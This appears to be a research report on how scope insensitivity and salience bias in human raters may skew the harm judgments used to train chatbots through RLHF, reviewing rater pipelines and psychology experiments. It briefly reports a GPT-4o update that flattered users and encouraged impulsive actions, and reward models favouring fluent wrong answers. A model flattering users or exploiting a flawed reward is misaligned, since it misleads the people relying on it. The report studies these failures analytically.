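# Scope Insensitivity and Salience Bias in Human Feedback on AI Harms

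## How judgments of harm become a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge which replies are harmful, and they train the chatbots partly on those judgments. Suppose one reply contains a slur and is seen by a single user, while another gives polite but slightly wrong medical advice that the chatbot repeats to a hundred thousand users. The medical advice may well do more damage in total, but a judge will probably catch the slur at once and could easily miss the medical error. Even a judge who catches the error sees only one conversation and can't tell how many other users received the same advice.

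Two psychological biases could distort people's judgments of harm. Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency for those judgments to change little, or not at all, when the number of people harmed changes greatly. Salience bias is the tendency to give a feature more weight than its consequences warrant because it catches attention or stirs feeling. If the people who judge AI outputs have these biases, training could produce a model that avoids offensive words but repeats small errors to everyone. Whether this happens depends on several steps between a person's reaction and the model's behavior, any of which can introduce, amplify or remove a fault.

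### How people give feedback

A rater, or annotator, is a person whom a developer pays or recruits to score or compare AI outputs. In one common task, the pairwise choice, the rater reads two replies to the same message and picks one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used this task. Workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For the data on harm, the workers acted as red-teamers, people who try to make a model produce harmful output so that its makers can fix the fault. They picked the more harmful of the two replies. The core dataset held about 42,000 of these choices.

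The researchers mostly let workers decide what "harmful" meant, hoping that the number and variety of workers would make up for loose instructions. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

Developers prefer to have raters compare pairs of outputs because people use number scales inconsistently. One rater may give a 6 to an output that another would give an 8. Reducing a complex judgment to a single score is also hard, as the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives the same reason for asking which of two outputs is better.

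Numerical ratings are still used, often alongside comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used both to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Their 40 contractors scored each output's quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had particular faults, such as sexual content, violent content, denigration of a protected class or harmful advice. They then ranked the outputs from best to worst. OpenAI had screened the contractors on four criteria. One was agreement with the researchers about overall quality, and the other three concerned sensitive material, defined as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings. Choosing raters partly for their ability to notice upsetting text was sensible, but it may have biased the data before rating began.

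Ordinary users also give feedback when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. Some paid reviewers now work from real conversations instead of staged ones. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put their number in the hundreds.

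Red-teaming also produces ratings of attack success. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 workers, who were told to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. That score measures the red-teamer's satisfaction with the attack, which is quite different from the harm the reply would do in the world. The project used the pairwise choices for training and the success scores to compare models.

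### How feedback reaches the model

Raters are slow and expensive, and training requires judgments on far more outputs than they could read, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people judged the same output, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses these records, called preference data, to train a reward model, which gives any output a single number predicting how well raters would like it. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

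In the slur example, raters see a few hundred pairs in which one reply contains a slur, and they nearly always mark that reply as worse. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives such replies low scores, including replies that no rater has seen. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes slurs rarer. If raters miss the medical error, however, the preference data don't reflect it, or worse, they record a preference for a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one.

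Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. The models scored a fluent, detailed reply that got the number of electors wrong much higher than one that admitted to not knowing. The researchers had written the wrong answer themselves, and it was unlike the model-written text the reward models had trained on, so the result is more a warning sign than a measurement. But the researchers also noticed that workers often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though checking a link takes seconds.

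Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on human rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. They then used it to apply this limited set of judgments more widely, training the chatbot on 31,000 prompts for which no human had judged any responses. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the preference data, but, as Coyne points out, they still train on the same human judgments.

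In commercial systems, the reward usually combines several signals, and their balance affects how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities rewarded in the company's training. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This could happen even if no rater badly misjudged any single reply.

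*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that human judgments also underlie the classifiers that screen outputs for safety and the benchmarks that test models before release. A blind spot that raters share could therefore affect both the training data and the tests meant to catch it.

### Written rules and AI judges

People no longer supply all of this feedback. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human choices for helpfulness but used an AI model, working from written principles, to supply the feedback on harm. Anthropic has since written a much longer set of principles for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses this document directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes another mixture, in which the company starts with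 written principles and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to help teach the model how to apply them.

An AI judge's scores depend a good deal on the wording of its prompt. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) prints the prompt for a model that scored replies for harmfulness from 1 to 10. The prompt's criteria are whether the reply is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. The medical advice could fail on the last point. But the prompt never mentions how many people a harm might reach, so a judge could follow it perfectly without considering that number.

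The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers still rely mainly on human feedback to make general-purpose models helpful and harmless. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work it gives to crowd workers.

### What makes a harm large

Judging whether feedback gets the size of a harm wrong requires some idea of the right size. Scope is how many people a harm reaches, or how much of it there is in total. Severity is how bad the harm is for each person affected. Probability is the chance that a person exposed to the output comes to harm. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lists all three separately among the factors that affect how much weight a potential harm should get, using "breadth" for scope.

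Vividness, by contrast, is how strongly an output catches a reader's attention or stirs feeling, so it depends on both the reader and the text. A vivid output can also be very harmful. A reply that urges someone toward suicide is both vivid and severe, and a rater who reacts strongly to it is making no mistake. Salience bias occurs only when the reaction is stronger than the consequences warrant.

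A simple benchmark combines the three consequences by multiplying them:

expected harm = people affected × severity for each × probability

"People affected" here means everyone the output reaches. As a hypothetical example, let one unit of severity be one bad day. The slur reaches one person and is certain to spoil that person's day, so its expected harm is 1 unit. The medical advice reaches 100,000 people. If one in a thousand acts on it and loses three days to illness, its expected harm is 100,000 × 1/1,000 × 3, or 300 units. If only one in a million does, the total drops to 0.3 units, and the slur is worse. So the benchmark does not always rank the widespread harm as worse. The ranking depends on the probability of harm, which nobody can determine from the reply alone.

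Two kinds of harm are especially easy to undercount on this measure. A diffuse harm has small or uncertain effects on many people, with no single identifiable victim. A subtle harm is one that a reader of a single output is unlikely to notice, such as a user's misplaced reliance on the AI. The medical advice is both, but a harm can be one without the other. A forged quotation in one student's essay is subtle but not diffuse, while an openly insulting message that a chatbot sends to a million people is widespread but obvious.

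Scope is hard to judge from a reply because it is seldom a property of the text. The advice reaches a hundred thousand people because many users ask similar questions and the model answers them in similar ways. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, reasoning that the model's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". A rater comparing two replies to one message doesn't see how the model answers everyone who asks something similar.

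The benchmark is also one moral position among several. It adds up harms across people, and many people would deny that any number of minor inconveniences can outweigh a serious wrong to one person. It leaves out consent, the vulnerability of the people involved, and whether the model caused the harm or only helped someone who did, all of which are on Anthropic's list. This report uses it as a baseline, so judgments that depart from it need explaining, but some may be justified.

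Whether a departure counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted from the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Ignoring scope is a mistake if their job is to estimate how much damage an output does. But if the developer wants them to report what their community finds intolerable, a heavy penalty for the slur may be the information it asked for.

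### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about this subject often conflate three claims: that raters misjudge the size of harms, that raters and red-teamers never encounter the large harms, and that training makes the model's priorities reflect either problem. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and each problem would need a different fix.

Testing the claim about misjudgment requires showing people harms that differ in scope and seeing whether their answers change. A dataset in which scope makes no difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters may only have been following instructions. In the instructions for their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues defined harm broadly enough to include harm to the environment and to institutions that people depend on. But for choosing between outputs that were harmful in different ways, they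 told raters to ask which was more likely to harm "an end user". A rater who followed that rule had no reason to consider how many people each output might harm.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no settled view of an unfamiliar, value-laden case and construct an answer on the spot from whatever stands out. In their analysis, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is evidence of instability, not direct evidence of scope insensitivity. It makes salience bias more plausible, because an answer built from whatever stands out will tend to favor what is vivid.

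The claim about exposure concerns the data, since even perfectly calibrated raters would miss large harms that never came up in it. Most of the red-teaming conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected lasted between one and four turns, which makes some of these harms nearly impossible to find. A worker can get a chatbot to produce a slur in four turns, but cannot observe a user coming to depend on the chatbot over six months, or a small error spreading through a population. Finding those harms would require different data.

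Training can pass on a rater's bias, dilute it among other reward signals, or create an imbalance that the raters never had. The Anthropic project offers a small example of how the last might happen. Its interface let workers say how strongly they preferred one reply to the other, but Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The reward model therefore received the same signal from a worker who thought one reply slightly worse as from a worker who thought it far worse.

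## Why judged harm grows slowly with the number of victims

Economists and psychologists have tested for more than thirty years whether people's judgments respond to scope, mostly using bird deaths, fraud victims and charity appeals. None of the experiments in this section involved AI, so they are only indirect evidence about raters. They also probably understate raters' insensitivity to scope, because participants usually read the number of victims in plain figures, which raters almost never see.

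### The oil-pond study

The best-known experiment came out of a legal dispute. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, the oil company Exxon expected claims for damage to wildlife and coastline that most Americans would never visit. These had no market price, so the only available method for valuing them was contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a public good to people and ask what they would pay for it. Exxon, which stood to gain if the method proved inaccurate, paid economists at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit research organization, to test its accuracy.

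Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) describe the test in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area filled in a booklet about migratory birds that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. Nets over the ponds would keep the birds out, and oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. Each shopper wrote down the most their household would agree to pay per year, in higher prices, for the nets. Each received one of three versions of the booklet at random, which gave the number of birds dying each year as 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

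The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The averages work out to 4 cents a bird for shoppers whose survey described 2,000 birds, and less than a twentieth of a cent for those whose survey described 200,000. Exxon funded the study, but Desvousges later recalled having expected the survey to pass this simple test, which is some reassurance.

The answers were messy, though, ranging from nothing to $1,550. The researchers discarded 29% of the original responses, mainly because people gave no figure or objected to the exercise, but other ways of cleaning the data led to much the same result. The wording is a more serious problem. To help people grasp the numbers, the researchers also described each one as a share of the region's 8.5 million birds, using the phrases "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". A respondent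 who cared about the population's survival, but not much about individual birds, could sensibly treat all three as a small loss.

That objection applies less easily to a companion experiment, which has had far less attention. The same team asked other shoppers to value emergency centers that would limit the damage from oil spills. Some read about local centers that could handle only small spills. Others read about a program with the same local centers plus regional ones for large spills, yet they didn't value it more highly. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993) suggest in *Contingent valuation* that oil spills provoke outrage, and that an outraged person may name the same sum for a minor spill as for a disaster.

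### Five ways a judgment can respond to scope

The term "scope insensitivity" is vague because judged harm can grow less than proportionally with the number of victims in very different ways. The table compares five simple rules for judging harm. Each sets the judged harm to one victim at 1, and severity is the same throughout. The constants are illustrative.

| Shape of response | Judged harm for *n* victims | 1 victim | 100 victims | 10,000 victims |
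|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *n* | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power law | √*n* | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₁₀ *n* | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | *n*^(−0.1) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The linear rule matches the expected-harm benchmark. Each hundredfold increase in victims multiplies judged harm by ten under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, but adds only two points under the logarithmic rule.

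Chatbots reach so many users that the choice between a linear and a logarithmic rule can change which harm a rater judges worse. Suppose a rater knew that a piece of slightly wrong medical advice would reach 100,000 users, and felt that a slur shown to one user was ten times as bad as the advice shown to one user. A linear rater would judge the advice 10,000 times worse than the slur. A logarithmic rater would count 100,000 users as only six times as important as one, and would still judge the slur worse. Raters can therefore get the ranking wrong even when they take some account of scope.

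The bird study's results fit some of these rules better than others. If 2,000 birds are worth $80, the linear rule predicts $8,000 for 200,000 birds, the power law $800, the logarithmic rule about $117 and the flat rule $80. The shoppers' average was $88, and a rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the margin of error on the $8 gap at about plus or minus $29. The linear and power-law predictions are therefore far too high, while the logarithmic prediction is right at the edge of the margin. A study of this size can barely distinguish a shallow curve from a flat line, so it is probably safer to cite it as evidence of a very weak response than of no response at all.

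### What passing a scope test proves

The bird study changed how economists design these surveys. In 1993, a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reported on whether contingent valuation was reliable enough for damage claims. According to Desvousges, the study figured prominently in the panel's decision to require a scope test, in which separate groups of people value different amounts of the same good and their answers have to change with the amount.

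Defenders of contingent valuation reply that insensitivity to scope is mostly a result of bad surveys, and that well-designed ones often pass scope tests. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, partly agreed in a foreword to the 2010 edition. Boyle argues that testing separate groups holds people to a standard they never have to meet in a shop, where they can compare alternatives side by side. In choice experiments, people pick among options that offer different amounts at different prices. Boyle cites work by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato in which this format produced more sensitivity to scope than a matching contingent valuation survey. (Developers face the same choice between separate and joint evaluation when they collect ratings of AI outputs.) But Boyle concedes that detecting a response to scope in contingent valuation surveys "remains a difficult task", and that choice experiments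 may exaggerate what people would really pay even more than contingent valuation does.

The defenders may be right, but passing a scope test requires only a statistically detectable rise in value. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that the differences they observed would have been significant with about 1,000 people in each group. Their preferred model put the average value at $59 for 2,000 birds and $71 for 200,000. With a larger sample and the same answers, the bird survey would have passed, even though a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average value by only a fifth. The defense is a good answer to the claim that people can't respond to scope, but a much weaker one to the worry that they respond far too little.

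A better defense of the shoppers is that their money is limited. An ordinary household couldn't pay $8,000 a year for bird nets, and someone who has already given $80 to birds may reasonably want to spend the next $80 on something else. Shoppers could therefore offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, even if they know that 200,000 deaths are much worse. This defense doesn't apply to raters, who spend no money when they give a high harm score, although the top of the rating scale also limits their answers.

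### From a number to a feeling

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, treat the dollar answers as expressions of attitude rather than as prices. A person who reads about the ponds probably pictures one exhausted bird, soaked in oil and unable to get out, and the feeling this image stirs determines the answer. The image is much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the dollar amount is too. Kahneman and colleagues apply the same idea to jurors who set punitive damages, and it does not seem limited to money. A rater who scores dangerous advice may well picture one user following it and base the score on that image.

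Taken strictly, that account predicts the same response however many victims there are. Psychophysical numbing, a slightly different idea, predicts that the response grows with the number of victims, but by less each time. One more candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one. People may respond to deaths in a similar way, with the first affecting them strongly and the ten-thousandth adding almost nothing to what they already feel. Reviewing this research in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) note that 300,000 deaths evoke much the same empathy as 200,000.

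It is less clear why feelings level off as the number of victims grows. People may lack the attention and imagination to feel more, or they may hold back on purpose because compassion for a crowd is painful and sometimes expensive. The difference matters for AI feedback because raters don't have to donate anything, so they have no financial reason to hold back. But their imagination is as limited as anyone's, and reading about suffering all day is still unpleasant.

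In charity experiments, donations can fall when the number of victims rises from one to two. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help one known person more readily than people who appear only as statistics. Lee-Robbins and Adar describe an experiment by Daniel Västfjäll and others in which people gave more to a child named Rokia alone than to Rokia together with a second child, Moussa. Donors also give more to a group they see as a single unit, such as a family, than to the same people presented as separate individuals.

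Lee-Robbins and Adar then showed people videos about a humanitarian crisis and gave them the chance to donate money. Videos built on photographs and stories of individuals raised the most, while videos that mixed those stories with data raised the least, even less than data alone. So telling people the size of a problem may weaken their response to the individuals they see.

This evidence supports only limited conclusions. Pooled results from many studies suggest that the identifiable victim effect is small on average, and some attempts to replicate it have failed. Weak versions of the treatment also do very little. Some chart designers draw each victim as a separate mark to make the numbers feel human, but Lee-Robbins and Adar report that this has at best a very small effect on giving. All of these experiments also measure generosity, and deciding whom to help is a different task from deciding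 how bad something was.

The proposed explanations are still useful because they predict which harms people are likely to underweight. Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi (2020), in *Is a ‘Bad Individual’ more Condemnable than Several ‘Bad Individuals’?*, collect four from earlier work. Identified victims are more vivid than statistical victims, their suffering is certain rather than a risk, they make up a larger share of the group in danger, and people usually hear about them after the damage is done. A chatbot's small medical error is likely to be underweighted for all four reasons. Its victims are anonymous, most users who see it will be fine, those who are harmed make up a tiny fraction of all users, and the rater judges the reply before any harm has happened.

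*Is an eye truly for an eye?*, by Tan, Anderson and Basu, describes an experiment that links scope neglect to vividness. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people to donate toward saving either one panda or four. People who saw a cute photograph of each panda offered about as much for one as for four, while those who saw plain dots instead offered much more for four. If that result carries over to harmful text, scope insensitivity and salience bias partly share a cause. Strong feeling about an output would make raters judge it more harmful and also make them less sensitive to how many people it reaches.

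### When more victims bring milder judgments

In 2010, Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell argued that judged harm can even fall as the number of victims rises, which they called the scope-severity paradox. This would correspond to the bottom row of the table.

Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* summarizes the researchers' first experiment, in which 60 people read about a financial adviser who had cheated either 3 or 30 clients. People who read about 3 victims judged the crime more serious and recommended a longer prison sentence. When asked to describe one of the victims, they also listed about three more traits than the other group. The researchers took this as a sign that people can picture a small number of victims more clearly, and that this leads them to judge the crime more harshly.

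In the second experiment, researchers tried to remove the effect. Participants read about a company whose tainted food had made people sick, and some also saw a photograph of one victim with her name and occupation. Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* (2010) reports that this made people see the crime as more severe and recommend a heavier punishment. Participants also imagined working for the company, and were less willing to report it when there were more victims. According to Cognition and Culture, people who could identify victims no longer punished the larger crime less, but they didn't punish it more either.

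In the third study, the researchers looked at 133 US cases from 2000 to 2009 in which someone's negligence had exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mold. Kellogg School of Management states that total damages fell as the number of victims rose. ABA Journal's *Study Shows Why Caylee Anthony Gets More Press than Mass Genocide* gives a more careful version, in which punitive damages fell and the total awarded *to each plaintiff* tended to be lower. This is a very different finding, because total damages can rise while the award per person falls. If one plaintiff wins $1 million and ten plaintiffs in another case win $400,000 each, the award per person has dropped by more than half, but the defendant pays four times as much. That would fit the ordinary pattern, in which judged harm grows with the number of victims, but more slowly.

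The drop in punitive damages is harder to explain away, because juries set those to punish, not to compensate. But court cases differ in other ways besides the number of victims. In a column quoted by the workplace-safety magazine Hazards, Ben Goldacre pointed out that cases with many victims may involve larger companies, which can afford better lawyers and have more people to share the blame. Given the laboratory results, he still thought it hard to dismiss the role of empathy. However, the first of those results is based on about 30 people per group.

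Most follow-up work has not tested the effect of the number of victims. Grolleau and colleagues asked 779 people in France to judge frauds committed by 1, 2 or 30 perpetrators. They found no clear sign that people judge an individual wrongdoer more leniently when there are many others. A companion study of environmental wrongdoing, which Ibanez and Mzoughi worked on, didn't support the paradox either. Neither result refutes the original claim about victims. In practice, a capped rating scale can also hide differences in judged severity. About half of the participants in the French study gave the fraud the highest rating available, 10 out of 10, which left them no way to rate another fraud as worse.

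The paradox may also depend on which numbers are compared. The first experiment compared 3 victims with 30, and the second compared 2 with 20. In a comment on Cognition and Culture's account, Brent Strickland noted that people represent very small numbers exactly and larger ones only roughly, so the effect might come from crossing that boundary. If so, judgments of 10, 20 and 30 victims should all be alike, which Strickland proposed testing. The result would matter for AI because the interesting comparisons there are between thousands of users and millions. Under Strickland's explanation, judgments in that range would be flat instead of falling.

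For now, the paradox seems worth testing on raters but a poor basis for predicting what they do. The broader finding that judged harm grows much more slowly than the number of victims doesn't depend on it.

### Blame is slow to scale down, and slower to scale than praise

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who saw a single case. In two sets of recent experiments, people compared two wrongs, which is closer to what a rater does when comparing two replies.

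Geiser, Silver and Small propose in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm* that people dislike appearing to make light of a wrong. This would make them willing to say that a worse act deserves more punishment, but reluctant to say that a lesser act deserves less. In four preregistered experiments with 2,931 people, the order in which people considered the acts affected their judgments. One group rated how much punishment the comedian Louis C.K. deserved for sexual misconduct, which the researchers treated as the lesser case, and then how much the film producer Harvey Weinstein deserved for his. The ratings averaged 4.9 and 7.8, a gap of 2.9 points. In another group, which rated Weinstein first, the gap was 2.1 points, and 17% of people gave both men the same rating, compared with 6% in the first group.

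Differences in fame and in the nature of the acts could confound that comparison, but the order effect also appeared in pairs of invented crimes that differed only in quantity. In one pair, an attacker stabbed either one elderly person or two. People recommended more similar prison sentences for the two attacks when they had judged the one with two victims first.

The wording of the question also mattered. In the last experiment, people saw two crimes together, such as a drunk driver who killed three people and another who killed one. They were more likely to call for equal punishment when asked which driver deserved *less* than when asked which deserved *more*. This suggests that asking for the more harmful of two replies, as Anthropic did with its red-teamers, is better than asking for the less harmful one, which may lead raters to treat a large harm and a small one as equal. However, the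 experiment was about crimes rather than chatbot replies, and people could call for equal punishment, whereas raters making a forced choice can't declare a tie.

Tan and colleagues compared blame with praise in four preregistered experiments with 1,617 people. Each participant read about two individuals or companies that had done the same kind of thing in different amounts. The acts were good in one version and bad in the other, and participants rated how much more praise or blame the more active party deserved, from 1 (equal) to 7 (much more).

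In the third experiment, for instance, Jackie spent 200 hours on graffiti and Kris spent 100. Jackie's extra praise averaged 3.71 when they were cleaning it off walls, while Jackie's extra blame averaged 2.77 when they were spraying it on. The same pattern held for donating and stealing money, for giving food to a food bank and stealing it from a shop, and for rescuing animals and killing them in product tests. The gap between praise and blame ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Earlier research had led many psychologists to expect the opposite, because people usually adjust blame more carefully than praise, for example by going easier on a wrong done on impulse.

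These participants saw both numbers, and many still judged the two wrongdoers to be nearly equal, so showing cases side by side evidently doesn't guarantee proportionate judgments. But nobody can say what the correct answer was, because "much more blameworthy" has no fixed meaning, and a person might reasonably think that stealing $350 from an employer shows about as bad a character as stealing $250. The difference between praise and blame is the solid finding, since the quantities were identical in both. If it extends to AI feedback, raters would give quantity more weight when judging how helpful a reply is than when judging how harmful it is.

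Tan and colleagues think the cause is emotion. In the graffiti experiment, people who judged the vandals reported a more emotional approach than people who judged the cleaners, and those who reported more emotion saw less difference between Jackie and Kris. But the researchers only measured emotion afterward and did not manipulate it, so something else could have caused both the emotion and the smaller difference. The reported emotion was also mild, averaging 2.38 on a 7-point scale among people who judged the vandals and 1.87 among those who judged the cleaners.

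In the fourth experiment, the gap between praise and blame was larger among people who cared a lot about animal welfare and nearly absent among those who cared little, although this interaction fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .061). The people most upset by a kind of harm might therefore be the worst at noticing how much of it there is. That would be a problem for developers who select raters for their ability to spot upsetting material, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

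## Why offensive and vivid acts are judged harshly

A weak response to numbers only partly explains why a rater would judge a slur seen by one user to be worse than a small harm to many thousands. The rater must also judge the slur itself harshly. Psychologists have found several features that make people condemn an act more strongly even when its consequences stay the same, and offensive chatbot replies tend to have most of them. None of the experiments in this section involved chatbots, so what the section says about raters is inferred from general psychology.

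Suppose one chatbot directs a slur at a user, and another politely advises 100,000 women to ask for slightly lower starting salaries than it suggests to men with the same background. A rater who reads one of the salary conversations sees a reasonable-looking figure and has nothing to compare it with.

### Aversion to the act itself

People may condemn a stabbing out of sympathy for the victim (outcome aversion) or because they find the act itself repellent (action aversion). The two usually occur together. To separate them, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, asked people how much it would upset them to stab a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife, which hurts nobody, and to see someone step on broken glass, which involves suffering but no attacker.

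In most of the experiments, people also judged dilemmas in which someone harms one person to save several others. Distress at the harmless acts predicted these judgments better than distress at suffering did. In the third experiment, with 73 people in each group, condemnation had a correlation of 0.49 with distress at the harmless acts and 0.15 with distress at suffering, and the second correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. Empathy may still matter. The dilemmas had potential victims on both sides, so someone who hates suffering had reasons both to condemn the act and to approve of it.

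The fifth experiment avoided that problem. People considered 23 ways in which a man might carry out a mercy killing at the request of a terminally ill friend, ranging from pills to a shot in the head. One group rated how wrong each method would be, and another rated how much suffering it would cause. A third group imagined acting out each method on a film set where nobody could get hurt, and rated how upsetting that would be. Wrongness correlated at 0.66 with how upsetting the pretend act was and at 0.68 with expected suffering. These two ratings were almost unrelated to each other, and together they accounted for 79% of the variation in wrongness between methods. People apparently condemned a method for how it would feel to perform as well as for the pain it would cause.

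One man dies in every version, so this experiment is about severity and the manner of the act, not scope. It does not show how much action aversion would still matter if one act had many more victims than another.

A slur may work like the stage knife. The word's long association with abuse could make it repellent in itself, so that a rater recoils even when a chatbot is quoting a historical document for a student. The salary advice has no such feature, because suggesting a number isn't a typical way of hurting anyone. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* describes omission bias as a well-researched preference for harm by omission over equal harm by action. Miller and colleagues explain this bias with similar reasoning, arguing that doing nothing has no distinctive look or feel that people could become averse to. If they are right, raters would also be lenient toward a chatbot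 that fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction.

### Impurity and quantity

Some acts offend people by seeming dirty, degrading or sacrilegious, whether or not they injure anyone. Psychologists call these purity violations. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, proposed that people treat such acts as a kind of contamination, in which a trace is nearly as bad as a large amount. They tested this by describing harmful and impure acts in smaller and larger quantities, such as punching one person or 20, or inappropriately touching one corpse or 20.

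In the first study, 177 people rated how wrong the acts were from 0 to 100. The larger quantity raised the ratings of harmful acts by an average of 14.6 points and those of impure acts by 4.2. In a second study, 81 people saw both versions of every act, and the increases were 12.0 and 2.9 points. A third study of 168 people used tiny quantities, such as a drop and a teaspoon, and found a smaller gap, with increases of 9.4 and 4.4 points. So people do consider quantity somewhat when they judge impurity, but much less than when they judge harm. Even the increases for harmful acts were modest, given that some quantities rose twentyfold or more.

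The difference isn't necessarily an error. Punching 19 more people injures 19 more people, but building a huge house on sacred ground instead of a tiny one may not hurt anyone further. Participants also called impure acts harmful, which is more worrying for AI feedback. In the second study, they rated these acts 55 out of 100 for harmfulness on average, compared with 68 for the harmful acts, although several of the impure acts had no obvious victim. Schein, Ritter and Gray argue in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* that people condemn disgusting acts largely because the acts seem harmful to them. Across three studies, perceived harm often accounted for the entire link between disgust and condemnation. A rater who gives a disgusting reply a high harm score may therefore be sincere, and asking about harm instead of offensiveness might not remove the influence of disgust.

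Researchers still disagree about how much judgments of impurity differ from judgments of harm. Experiments by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe suggested that innocent intentions excuse harmful acts much more than impure ones. Participants judged accidentally poisoning a coworker far less wrong than doing it on purpose, but accidentally rinsing one's mouth with urine only slightly less wrong. Critics objected that the impure acts were also stranger, and that people usually did them to themselves. Kupfer (2020) matched the acts more closely and found no reliable difference in how much intent mattered, but used only 14 scenarios.

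Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, repeated that experiment with 70 scenarios and analyzed answers from 226 people. In one scenario, a passenger leaving a subway car either pulls the emergency brake or passes gas, on purpose or by accident. Intent made both kinds of act seem much worse, by 1.31 standard deviations for harmful acts and 1.04 for impure ones. The difference that earlier researchers reported is therefore probably real but small. This result concerns intent, not quantity, but it is also a reason for caution about Rottman and Young's result, because they matched their harmful and impure acts for severity but not for strangeness, which could account for part of the gap.

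Obscene and sexual outputs fit the purity category better than slurs do. One of the impure acts in Rottman and Young's study was whispering obscenities into a priest's ear for either an instant or a minute. A slur attacks someone, so people may judge it mainly as a harm. But if raters respond to it as a forbidden word, they might give similar scores to a reply with one slur and a reply with ten.

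### Harm that looks deliberate

People also judge the same damage to be larger when someone caused it on purpose. In one experiment in Ames and Fiske's *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), people read about a town with a water shortage, watched a list of its losses flash by, such as $600 in crops, and estimated the total. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, some believed a drought had caused the shortage, while others believed a man had deliberately diverted the water.

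The true total was $2,862. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, the average estimate was $2,753 among people who didn't think the harm was deliberate and $5,120, which is 79% too high, among people who did. The experiment had only 55 participants, but the overestimate persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate. It also persisted when people could enter punitive damages separately, so they weren't just using the total to express their anger.

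This is better evidence of a mistake than the findings on action aversion or impurity, because the question had a correct answer. Ames and Fiske attribute the mistake to a desire to blame, which leads people to build a case against the wrongdoer. Researchers usually infer this desire from how blameworthy people consider someone, which makes the explanation somewhat circular. Ames and Fiske later developed more direct measures of the desire to blame in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*.

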